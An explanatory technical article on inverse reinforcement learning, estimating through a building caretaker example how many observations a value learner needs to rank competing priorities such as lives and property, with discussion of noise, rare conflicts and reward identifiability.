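# How many observations a value learner needs to rank competing human priorities

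## Value learners, demonstrations and priority orderings

A value learner is a system that infers a person's goals from their behaviour or answers, in order to act on them. Suppose one watches the caretaker of an apartment building. On most days the caretaker tests smoke alarms, clears bicycles and boxes out of the corridors and checks that the fire doors close. This work protects both the residents and the landlord's property, so a caretaker would do it whichever they cared about more. After a year the learner could predict the caretaker's mornings quite well and still not know which comes first. It would learn more from a fire in which the caretaker had time either to rescue a resident asleep on the third floor or to save the landlord's valuable archive from the basement, but not both.

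The trip is a conflict, meaning a situation in which the best action differs between the rival orderings of the caretaker's priorities. The daily rounds are ambiguous observations, because the rival orderings predict them equally well. How long a learner must watch before it can rank someone's priorities depends heavily on how often conflicts occur. It also depends on what the ranking means and what the learner's designers want to use it for, and explaining both requires some formal definitions.

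### The caretaker's job as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the watched person's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices that follow one another under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- States, written s, are the conditions the building can be in: which alarms work, which corridors are blocked, whether something is burning and where.
- Actions, written a, are what the caretaker can do next, such as testing an alarm, clearing a corridor or climbing to the third floor.
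- Transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′. They depend only on the present state and action and not on how the building got there, which is what "Markov" means.
- The reward function, r(s, a), gives each situation and action a number for how good it is by the caretaker's lights.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

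A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted reward. To compare single actions, researchers use the quantity

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the best expected total from s′ onward. Clearing a corridor shows why the second term matters. The work is tedious and brings nothing in itself, and nearly all of its value lies in fires that may come later.

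A whole building has far too many states for a learner to estimate a separate reward for each. Designers therefore write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation:

r(s, a) = w₁ f₁(s, a) + w₂ f₂(s, a).

Here f₁ is the number of lives saved, f₂ is the value of the property saved, in thousands of pounds, and w₁ and w₂ are the feature weights. The features are given, and the learner has to find the weights. Because Q adds up expected discounted rewards, it is the same weighted sum with each feature replaced by its expected discounted total.

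Suppose that one morning's alarm test saves, in expectation, 0.002 lives and £400 of property. Ignoring effort, any caretaker who puts positive weight on both lives and property prefers testing to skipping, so observing the test doesn't reveal the ratio of the weights. In the fire, the trip upstairs has an even chance of saving the resident (0.5 lives in expectation), and the trip to the basement saves an archive worth £200,000. Going upstairs is better exactly when a life counts for more than £400,000, or 0.5w₁ > 200w₂, where w₁ is the weight on a life and w₂ is the weight on £1,000 of property.

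The choice of features is already an assumption about the person. *Data for IRL*, a forum post on what data such learners need, gives the example of an agent that fetches a key from one corner of a room and opens a chest in another. When the data had no feature for holding the key, a standard algorithm inferred some reward along the route. A learner with no feature for who is at home might likewise infer that the caretaker prefers the third floor.

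### Inferring rewards from imperfect choices

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its designers supply. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Two need the person's entire policy. The third, which Ng and Russell considered the more realistic case, needs only a finite set of demonstrations, meaning recorded stretches of the person's behaviour in known situations. They also noted that a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty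 the field still faces.

Economists had worked on nearly the same problem for longer. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures and find that they developed similar mathematics for different reasons. Ng and Russell wanted models of human and animal learning, and reward functions that could guide an artificial agent. Economists wanted to predict how people would respond to policies nobody had tried. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data alone could hardly show what a lower tax would do. A model of what car owners want can at least simulate the effect. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

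People do not always take the best action, even by their own standards, so most methods assume noisily rational choice: better options are chosen more often but not always. The usual formula is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

with the sum running over every action a′ available in s. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability.

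Two possible caretakers both have w₂ = 1 and β = 0.01. The first values a life at £1 million (w₁ = 1,000), so the trip upstairs is worth 500 and the trip to the basement 200, and the formula gives a 95% chance of going upstairs. The second values a life at £100,000 (w₁ = 100), so the trips are worth 50 and 200, and the chance of going upstairs is about 18%. A single trip upstairs is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a caretaker places the higher value on a life. With the same β, the formula also predicts that both caretakers test the alarms on barely more than half of all mornings, because any one test matters so little. That is unrealistic, and using one β for both fires and quiet mornings is a strong assumption.

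The formula has two interpretations. Rawat and Rust trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices. In that tradition, the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see some of their reasons, so the choices look random. Machine learning researchers often attribute the randomness to the person's errors instead. The two versions agree for a single choice but compute Q slightly differently when more decisions follow.

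Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists three standard models of behaviour. The first is perfect optimality, and the second is the noisy formula, which Skalse calls Boltzmann rationality. In the third, the person gives up some reward to keep their choices as random as possible. Skalse defends the third model with the example of a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes. People who know they make mistakes tend to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin.

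### What "lives over property" can mean

The simplest reading, that lives have the larger weight, is meaningful only once the units are fixed. The caretaker who values a life at £1 million has a weight of 1,000 on lives and 1 on property when property is measured in thousands of pounds. If property is measured in units of £10 million instead, its weight becomes 10,000, ten times the weight on a life, but the caretaker's choices stay the same. The overall size of the weights doesn't matter on its own either, because multiplying both by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged.

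Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with several objectives, are familiar with this problem. The UK government's guidance on the *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* warns that a unit on one scale does not necessarily equal a unit on another, and that analysts must not derive weights from importance alone. In its example of a family choosing a car, safety is important but should get a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe. The guidance recommends "swing weights", which reflect how far apart the best and worst options are on each criterion and how much that gap matters.

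A weight should grow when the range of outcomes grows, but people do not make this adjustment on their own. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on ways to elicit weights. When participants rated importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range. A value learner that asks the caretaker to rate the importance of life from 0 to 100 would probably get the same high number whether the options differed by a whole life or by a one-in-a-million risk.

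An exchange rate avoids the problem because it includes its units. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the amount a person must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. For the caretaker this is the ratio of the weights, £1 million per life. "Lives over property" then means that the rate is high, but how high it must be to favour the life depends on the case. At £1 million per life, the caretaker leaves a £200,000 archive to burn for an even chance of saving the resident. If the archive is worth £600,000, the same caretaker goes to the basement for the archive instead. Someone with a rate of £50 million per life would go upstairs for the resident in both cases, and both people might sincerely say they put lives first.

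The strictest reading is a lexicographic ordering, in which property counts only when the options tie on lives. No saving of property can then justify an option that is worse on lives, however small the added risk of death. Almost everything the caretaker does slightly changes somebody's risk of death, so ties hardly ever occur, and the caretaker could not fix a leaking roof while there was another alarm to test. A looser rule is closer to how institutions behave. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) concentrates on "compensatory" methods, in which a good result on one criterion can offset a poor one on another, and lists lexicographic methods as an alternative. It adds that analysts can set an absolute minimum on each criterion and reject any option that falls below it before weighing the rest. A caretaker might similarly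 never leave an escape route blocked, but trade off everything else.

A learner whose reward is a weighted sum of features can represent any finite exchange rate between them, but it cannot exactly represent a lexicographic ordering that puts lives first. In any finite list of situations, a large enough weight on lives produces the same choices as that ordering, so the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour.

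### What the learner is for

The most modest aim is to predict what the caretaker will do in situations like those already on record. This can be done without learning the right reward, and sometimes without learning any reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This is possible because the reward is a weighted sum of features, so the value of a policy is w · μ, where w is the vector of weights and μ is the vector of the policy's expected discounted feature totals. If a copy of the caretaker saves as many lives and as much property as the original in expectation, its value is the same under every w. If the totals differ by a distance of at most ε, the values differ by at most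 ε times the length of w.

Prediction of this kind can work well on real data. Rawat and Rust cite a 2008 study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, in which Brian Ziebart and colleagues used IRL to predict nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing. But a learner can also predict behaviour while explaining very little about what people want. Rawat and Rust point out that it can set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. That reward reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly but contains nothing about lives or property.

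Recovering a person's priority ordering is a different task from imitating their behaviour. According to Skalse, a system meant to imitate someone can attribute the wrong motives to them without harm, as long as the imitation improves, but a system meant to understand their preferences has to get the motives right. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a similar distinction and describes apprenticeship learning as the search for a reward that is useful for matching human behaviour.

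The two aims need very different amounts of data. By standard sampling theory, the learner needs about 385 independent mornings to estimate how often the caretaker starts with the east stairwell, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence. Those mornings would reveal almost nothing about how the caretaker ranks lives against property. Even 385,000 would be no more informative if no conflict between the two ever arose and routine choices were the same under both orderings. When a conflict does arise, the learner needs to know only which side of £400,000 the caretaker's rate falls on, and a few such fires would make that fairly clear even if the caretaker's choices were noisy.

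A third aim is to act well in new situations, which is the usual reason for wanting a reward function. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk by imitation and failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A second robot, trained on an inferred reward function designed to carry over to new conditions, developed a new crawling gait. Skalse finds that the ambiguity left in an inferred reward is usually harmless while the environment stays the same, but is too great to guarantee good behaviour once the environment changes.

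Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quantify this aim. For each environment in a given set, they take the policy that is best under the learned reward and measure how far it falls short of the best possible policy under the person's true reward. The learner's score is its shortfall in the worst environment. The number of demonstrations needed to lower that score therefore depends on which environments are in the set, and it can be smaller or much larger than the number needed to recover the ordering. If the caretaker's learner moves to a building where protecting people never conflicts with protecting property, it can act well without knowing the exchange rate. If it moves to a hospital with an expensive laboratory, "above £400,000" may be far too vague, because the right choices there could depend on whether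 the rate is £2 million or £20 million.

Sample complexity is the number of observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Researchers can choose what to count. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that acts on a person's behalf in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration only when it surprises the person by acting worse than the person would have. They count these surprises, so a year without a fire in the building can add nothing to the total, which rises the first time the learner heads for the wrong floor in a fire.

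## How evidence adds up when most observations are ambiguous

Suppose the learner has narrowed the caretaker's priorities down to two orderings, lives first or property first. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has a simple form when there are only two rivals:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if lives come first) / (chance of the observation if property comes first).

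The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a caretaker of either kind tests the alarms on 98% of mornings, the ratio is 0.98/0.98 = 1 for a test and 0.02/0.02 = 1 for a skipped test, so neither observation changes the odds. A year of such mornings doesn't change them either, because 1³⁶⁵ = 1. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same behaviour in the standard Bayesian version of IRL, which assigns equal likelihood to all reward functions that fit a demonstration equally well. The odds stay fixed only if the predictions match exactly. A thousand observations with a ratio of 1.001 each would multiply the odds by about 2.7.

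The calculation also needs starting odds, and odds that look neutral can be badly biased. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a uniform prior, which gives every reward function the same starting probability. Suppose the caretaker's learner gives equal probability to all pairs of weights between 0 and 1, with property measured in thousands of pounds. Going upstairs in the fire is right only if 0.5w₁ > 200w₂, which is true for 1 in 800 pairs. The learner would start at 799 to 1 in favour of saving the archive, purely because of the units. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that a uniform distribution over reward functions can favour some policies over others, so the problem goes beyond units. Even odds between the two orderings avoid this particular bias, but they are also an assumption.

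### How many conflicts settle one pair

Only conflicts change the odds that the caretaker puts lives first. Suppose that in a share e of conflicts the caretaker errs by doing what the opposite ordering recommends, and that e is the same whichever ordering they hold. A trip upstairs then has probability 1 − e if lives come first and e if property does, so it multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/e. A trip to the basement divides them by the same number.

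Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If lives really do come first, the log-odds rise by ln((1 − e)/e) with probability 1 − e and fall by the same amount with probability e. The average change per conflict is therefore

(1 − e) ln((1 − e)/e) − e ln((1 − e)/e) = (1 − 2e) ln((1 − e)/e).

Gu and Xu derive this formula in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) for a computer that compares two items with an unreliable test. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013) uses a similar model of error for people. It assumes a fixed chance that the person chooses a worse action, and updates by Bayes' rule after each choice.

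With e = 0.1, the average gain per conflict is 0.8 × 2.20, or about 1.76. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to log-odds of 4.60, and 4.60/1.76 gives 2.6 conflicts, or about three. This slightly understates the number, because each conflict multiplies or divides the odds by nine. Two more trips upstairs than to the basement make the odds 81 to 1, just short of the target, and three more make them 729 to 1. Reaching a lead of three takes three conflicts about 73% of the time and five conflicts another 20% of the time. The average number needed is about 3.7, and Gu and Xu's formula gives an upper bound of 3.75.

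A learner that stops as soon as the odds reach a set level is running the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. A better algorithm therefore cannot lower that average unless it gets different observations or makes further assumptions about the person.

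### Waiting for a conflict

If one observation in 1,000 is a conflict, the learner needs 1,000 times as many observations as conflicts. The simple estimate of 2.6 conflicts becomes 2,600 observations on average, and the more exact 3.7 becomes about 3,700. At one observation a day, 3,700 observations take about ten years.

Some learners will also need many more observations than average, because conflicts turn up by chance. When a share q of observations are conflicts, the chance of seeing none in n observations is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 1/1,000, this chance is 37% after 1,000 observations and 5% after about 3,000, when one learner in twenty would still be at even odds on the ranking. A learner needs about 6,300 observations for a 95% chance of seeing at least three conflicts.

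The table shows the average number of observations needed to go from even odds to at least 99 to 1. The figures come from the formulas above, not from experiments, and the observation counts are rounded.

| Share of conflicts in which the person errs (e) | Average gain in log-odds per conflict | Conflicts needed | Observations if 1 in 100 is a conflict | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
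| 0.01 | 4.50 | 1.0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.65 | 2.2 | 220 | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 3.7 | 370 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 6.6 | 660 | 6,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 14.8 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 | 590,000 |

Making conflicts ten times rarer always multiplies the number of observations needed by ten. Raising the error share e from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies it by only about four, but the number grows without limit as e approaches one half, where the person's choices no longer depend on how they rank the priorities.

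### How large e and the conflict rate might be

Studies that repeat the same moral question give a rough idea of e. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people departed from their own usual answer 12–14% of the time on three controversial comparisons, and 1% of the time or less on three that nearly everyone answered the same way. Accidental selections probably explain little of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in under 2% of trials.

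*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later study of 404 people, found that they changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time on average. Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight listed features favoured the same patient, so people were most consistent on the questions that least required them to trade one consideration against another. A learner that estimated the error rate e from easy choices might settle on 0.01 and stop after a single conflict with 99% confidence. If the true rate for hard choices were 0.14, the learner would be wrong 14% of the time.

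These percentages are only a stand-in for e, because they come from hypothetical cases and miss any mistake that a person makes every time. Some of the changes may also not be errors. Keswani and colleagues found that answers varied more among people who weighed more features and on comparisons those people found harder, and they argue that this variation is not just random noise. Some participants may have changed their minds. If that can happen within two weeks, then when a learner needs ten years to collect four conflicts, the first fire may be evidence about priorities the caretaker no longer holds.

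The conflict rate depends on which principles the learner compares. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. A language model judged which reply each of 21 principles favoured, and at least two principles favoured different replies in 15–20% of cases. But 21 principles form 210 pairs. If each of those cases had involved only one conflicting pair, the average pair would have conflicted less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The real average is higher, because several pairs can conflict in one case, but some pairs never conflicted.

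A learner that only watches people has no way to filter for situations in which values conflict, but designers can avoid much of the wait by building a dataset of them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) generated scenarios in which two pieces of advice express different values, and kept only those that several language models classified as real conflicts.

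### More than two priorities

There are k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 ways to order k priorities, which is 3,628,800 for ten priorities. An error-free yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit of information, so n comparisons can distinguish at most 2ⁿ orderings. Since 2²¹ is about 2.1 million and 2²² is about 4.2 million, ranking ten priorities takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives the same argument for rankings in general.

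For ten priorities, 22 comparisons are also enough if the learner can choose which priorities to compare. For longer lists, the bit count can be slightly too low. It gives 45 comparisons for sixteen items, but *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) proves that they take 46.

Errors raise the minimum because each answer carries less information. According to Gu and Xu, a comparison that comes out wrong with probability e supplies at most

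I(e) = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. With e = 0.1 that is 0.53 bits, so a learner that wants to be nearly certain of the ordering of ten priorities needs at least about 41 comparisons on average. For long lists of n items, they prove that the number required is close to

(1/I(e) + 1/((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e))) × n log₂ n.

The first term is the number of observations needed to find the ordering. The second is roughly the number needed to check each item against the next one down, which a learner would have to do even if it were given the correct list.

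### Why neighbouring priorities must conflict

Suppose the caretaker ranks four things in this order: lives, the residents' privacy, the landlord's property and the look of the building. Swapping privacy and property doesn't change the order of any other pair, since lives still rank above both and the look of the building still ranks below both. If privacy and property never conflict, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two orderings, so the learner cannot tell them apart however many observations it makes.

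Transitivity can supply some of the missing pairs, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Suppose the caretaker enters a flat without permission to check on a tenant who has stopped answering the door. On another day, the caretaker lets a leak ruin a ceiling rather than enter a flat uninvited. The learner can infer that lives rank above property without seeing the two conflict. Transitivity can't order adjacent priorities, because it needs a third priority ranked between them. If privacy ranked last, lives and property would be adjacent, and the learner would need to see a direct conflict between them.

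An ordering of k priorities has k − 1 neighbouring pairs, and error-free answers about all of them fix the whole ordering. Nine comparisons can therefore be enough to rank ten priorities, but the learner doesn't know in advance which nine to make, so in the worst case it needs 22.

A learner that doesn't choose its comparisons does much worse. Ten priorities form 45 pairs. If error-free comparisons arrived in random order and no pair came up twice, the chance that the first 22 included all nine neighbouring pairs would be about 1 in 1,800. The learner would have to see 42 of the 45 pairs to have an even chance of seeing all nine. Jamieson and Nowak prove a similar result for rankings in which the items are points in space and a person prefers those nearest to some ideal point. A learner that chooses its comparisons well can find such a ranking with very few of them, but one that picks them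 at random has to see almost all the pairs.

In everyday life some pairs come up far more often than others, and the number of observations needed depends mostly on the rarest neighbouring pair. Suppose eight of the nine neighbouring pairs each come into conflict once in 100 observations and the ninth once in 10,000. On average, the learner sees all of the first eight within about 270 observations but needs about 10,000 to see all nine. With an error share of 0.1, reaching odds of 99 to 1 on the ninth pair alone takes about 37,000 observations.

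Some pairs of values may, by their nature, rarely conflict. The ten basic human values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list also form 45 pairs, and *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) draws its 36 conflict scenarios from only 12 of them. In one scenario, power conflicts with universalism because an upstream country plans a dam that would harm its neighbours downstream. Power and achievement, by contrast, have compatible goals in Schwartz's theory, and one action often serves both. A person may still care slightly more about one of them, but a learner would have few chances to find out which.

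The argument about neighbours applies to pure orderings, in which privacy ranks above or below property whatever the amounts. It doesn't always apply to a learner that uses exchange rates. If the learner knew that the caretaker valued a life at £1 million and would accept up to 500 uninvited entries into flats to save a life, it could work out that each entry counts for £2,000. It would then have a rate for privacy against property without having seen the two in conflict. But estimating a rate usually takes many conflicts at different stakes, whereas an ordering requires only the direction of each preference.

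### Near-ties

So far e has been the same in every conflict. Under the noisily rational formula it depends on how much better one option is:

e = 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)),

where Δ is the difference in Q between the two options. With β = 0.01, as before, the caretaker who values a life at £1 million errs about 5% of the time when the archive is worth £200,000. When it is worth £490,000, Δ falls from 300 to only 10 and the error share rises to 47.5%. It would take about 900 fires of the second kind to distinguish this caretaker, at 99 to 1, from one who prefers the archive by the same small margin.

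If g is the gap between e and one half, the average gain in log-odds is about 8g² when g is small, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of conflicts required. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) proves that ranking a whole list depends on g² in the same way, even when the learner chooses which items to compare. Its lower bound sums a term proportional to 1/g² for each item, where g is the smaller of the item's gaps with its neighbours in the ranking. Suppose that, in a list of ten, two neighbours are nearly tied with g = 0.01 and the other eight items all have g = 0.4. The two contribute 10,000 each to the sum of 1/g², and the other eight contribute 50 in total.

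A learner can avoid these extra observations if it doesn't have to find the exact order. Some of the earlier work that Ren and colleagues review allows the ranking to misorder pairs whose gap is within a chosen tolerance. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (Balcan, Vitercik and White, 2016) takes a similar approach to predicting which of two bundles of goods a person prefers. For many kinds of preference, its guarantee covers only bundles whose values differ by at least a set factor. This compromise is often sensible, because if two options are nearly tied due to the person valuing them almost equally, choosing the wrong one does that person little harm.

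### Observations that share a cause

All these counts assume that errors in different observations are independent once the ordering is fixed. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on this when it multiplies the probabilities of all the choices in a demonstration, and Ren and colleagues state it as a common assumption in work on ranking.

Actions in real situations are often not independent evidence. During a fire, the caretaker might run to the stairs, climb three floors, break open a door and wake the resident. Suppose ten such actions all followed from a single decision to go upstairs. With e = 0.1, a learner should multiply its odds by 9. If it recorded each action as a separate conflict, it would multiply them by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion.

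A shared cause can also affect what the caretaker does across separate fires. The landlord may have issued a written procedure that the caretaker follows regardless of their own priorities, or the caretaker may have a lasting false belief about which floors are occupied. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a cause makes the caretaker act on the opposite ordering in most fires. The learner's odds that the caretaker really prefers lives can then never rise above 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, however many times it sees the caretaker go upstairs, because each new trip fits the hidden cause as well as a real preference for lives.

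Computer scientists face an extreme version of this problem when repeating a comparison always gives the same answer, right or wrong. Gu and Xu cite a proof that an algorithm cannot be nearly certain of sorting a long list correctly if it can compare each pair only once and errors are possible. Jamieson and Nowak allow for such persistent errors by seeking only an approximately correct ranking. For the caretaker's learner, five conflicts in different buildings under different landlords would be better evidence than five fires under the same written procedure.

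## What unlimited observation of behaviour leaves undecided

A learner with enough observations can distinguish two orderings that conflict only once in 10,000 observations, but no amount of observation can distinguish two reward functions that predict the same behaviour in every situation the learner will ever see. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the right answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* what a learner that only watches could work out from unlimited data. If every state keeps recurring, the share of visits on which the person takes each action approaches its true probability, and so does the frequency of each next state. The learner can therefore work out the whole policy and all the transition probabilities, which leaves only the reward unknown.

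Ng and Russell noted in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Together these rewards form the feasible reward set. It always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good, and a reward of 1 for whatever the caretaker does and 0 for anything else. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an online introduction to the field, calls some of these solutions "just silly". Ng and Russell avoided them by looking for the reward that separates the observed policy most widely from its alternatives.

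The zero reward does little harm to a ranking of lives and property because it assigns no value to either. A learner can also rule it out when the caretaker's choices are noisy, since a caretaker with zero reward would take every available action equally often. The danger comes from rewards that fit the caretaker's behaviour perfectly but rank lives and property in the wrong order.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

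Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data unchanged. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Scaling cannot reverse an ordering, because it preserves the ratio between weights. A caretaker with weights of 1,000 and 1 values a life at £1 million, and so does one with weights of 3,000 and 3. Scaling has no effect on perfectly optimal behaviour, and a change in β can hide its effect on noisy behaviour.

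Potential shaping is harder to see through. A potential, Φ, gives each state a number, and the new reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the reward may now depend on the next state, s′, as well. The person receives an advance on entering a state with a high potential, and pays it back while they stay there or when they leave.

For the caretaker who values a life at £1 million, the trip upstairs is worth 500 and the trip to the basement 200. With γ at 0.9 per day, we assign a potential of 1,000 to the state in which the fire is out and the archive is safe in the building, and 0 to every other state. The trip to the basement leads to that state, so its immediate reward rises from 200 to 200 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,100. On each later day the archive stays where it is, and the reward changes by 0.9 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −100. Discounted back to the day of the fire, these deductions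 total 900, so the trip is still worth 200. The trip upstairs is still worth 500.

Shaping therefore never changes which course of action is better overall, and it cannot reverse the ordering behind the caretaker's choices in this building. But a designer who inferred that ordering from the immediate rewards, 1,100 against 500, would get it backwards.

The learner's ordering is less reliable in a new environment. Rawat and Rust show that rewards which explain the same behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. Suppose that in a new building the landlord's insurers collect a rescued archive the day after a fire. The caretaker would still go upstairs, because the resident is worth 500 and the archive 200. A learner that has stored 1,100 for the trip to the basement and −100 for each day afterwards now counts only one day's deduction, so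 it values the trip at 1,100 − 0.9 × 100 = 1,010 and leaves the resident. The shaping formula would have subtracted 1,000 on the day the archive left, but the learner never saw an archive leave, so it never learned this deduction.

A third kind of change concerns chance outcomes. The trip upstairs has an even chance of success, and three quite different rewards all give it an average of 500:

- 1,000 for a rescue and 0 for a failed attempt
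- 500 either way, as if the caretaker valued trying
- 0 for a rescue and 1,000 for a failed attempt, as if the caretaker wanted the resident to die

Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same. No amount of observation in this building can distinguish the three rewards. But if breathing equipment raises the chance of a rescue to 90%, the trip becomes worth 900, 500 or 100, depending on the reward, and under the last one the learner would fetch the archive instead.

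Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. Wherever the new building's transition probabilities differ from the old one's, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give actions any average value. They note that the result depends on allowing rewards to vary with the next state. If the designers assume that the reward is a weighted sum of lives and property actually saved, a rescue has the same value however likely it was, and only the first of the three rewards still fits. This assumption rules out redistribution, but it could be wrong about a caretaker who cares about having tried.

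### One building gives a range of weights

Even when the features are fixed, the learner still has to find their weights. Suppose first that the caretaker always takes the best action. In a fire, the caretaker gives up a £200,000 archive for a 50% chance of saving the resident, which puts the exchange rate above £400,000 per life. On another day, the caretaker moves £50,000 of equipment away from a leak, although checking a faulty alarm first would have cut someone's risk of death by one percentage point. That puts the rate below £5 million. If the building offers no other conflicts, further observation will not narrow this range, because a perfect caretaker makes the same choices each time. The learner could not predict whether the caretaker would give up a £1 million painting for a 50% chance of saving someone, because that depends on whether the rate is above £2 million.

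Errors help the learner here because their frequency shows how close each choice was. Suppose the caretaker is noisily rational and goes upstairs in 95% of fires when the archive is worth £200,000, but in 27% when it is worth £600,000. The log-odds of going upstairs are then 3 and −1 respectively. Under the usual formula they fall linearly as the archive's value rises, so they reach zero at £500,000. At that point the caretaker is indifferent between the archive and half a life in expectation, and so values a life at £1 million. The learner has found the rate exactly without knowing β.

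Neither kind of caretaker reveals a rate if lives and property never come apart. Suppose that everything the caretaker can do to protect people also protects property in the same proportion, £200,000 per life. The alarm test that saves 0.002 lives and £400 of property fits this pattern. With property measured in thousands of pounds, the value of any action is then

(w₁ + 200w₂) × (expected lives saved),

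and the caretaker's behaviour depends on the weights only through the sum w₁ + 200w₂. Three caretakers for whom this sum is 1,200 behave identically, down to the last error:

| Weight on a life (w₁) | Weight on £1,000 of property (w₂) | What the caretaker wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Both, at £1 million per life |
| 0 | 6 | Property only |
| −200 | 7 | Property, and fewer living residents |

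The weights that fit the data now include both orderings of the priorities, and even weights under which the caretaker wants people to die. Ng and Russell's idea of choosing the reward that favours the observed behaviour over the alternatives by the widest margin would select among these weights arbitrarily. If the designers capped each weight at 1, the margin would be widest with both weights at 1, and the learner would conclude that the caretaker values a life at £1,000.

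### What a second building adds

Watching the three caretakers in a hundred more buildings with £200,000 of property per life would not distinguish them, but watching them in a warehouse with a few flats above it would, if the same precautions there protected £1 million of property per life. The strength of their preference for testing the alarms would then depend on w₁ + 1,000w₂, which is 2,000 for the first caretaker, 6,000 for the second and 6,800 for the third. All three would still prefer testing to skipping, but to different degrees. If β is 0.01 and a test saves 0.002 lives, the first tests on 51% of mornings and the second on 53%. Telling those two apart at odds of 99 to 1 would take nearly 6,000 mornings on average, so even an identifiable ordering can take thousands of observations to learn.

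*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. The first is in how a reward is written down, which they consider superficial. The second can be removed by observing behaviour in more environments, which the learner may choose in their model. The unknown exchange rate is clearly of the second kind. Cao and colleagues asked how many environments are enough when the learner cannot choose them, and found that two often are.

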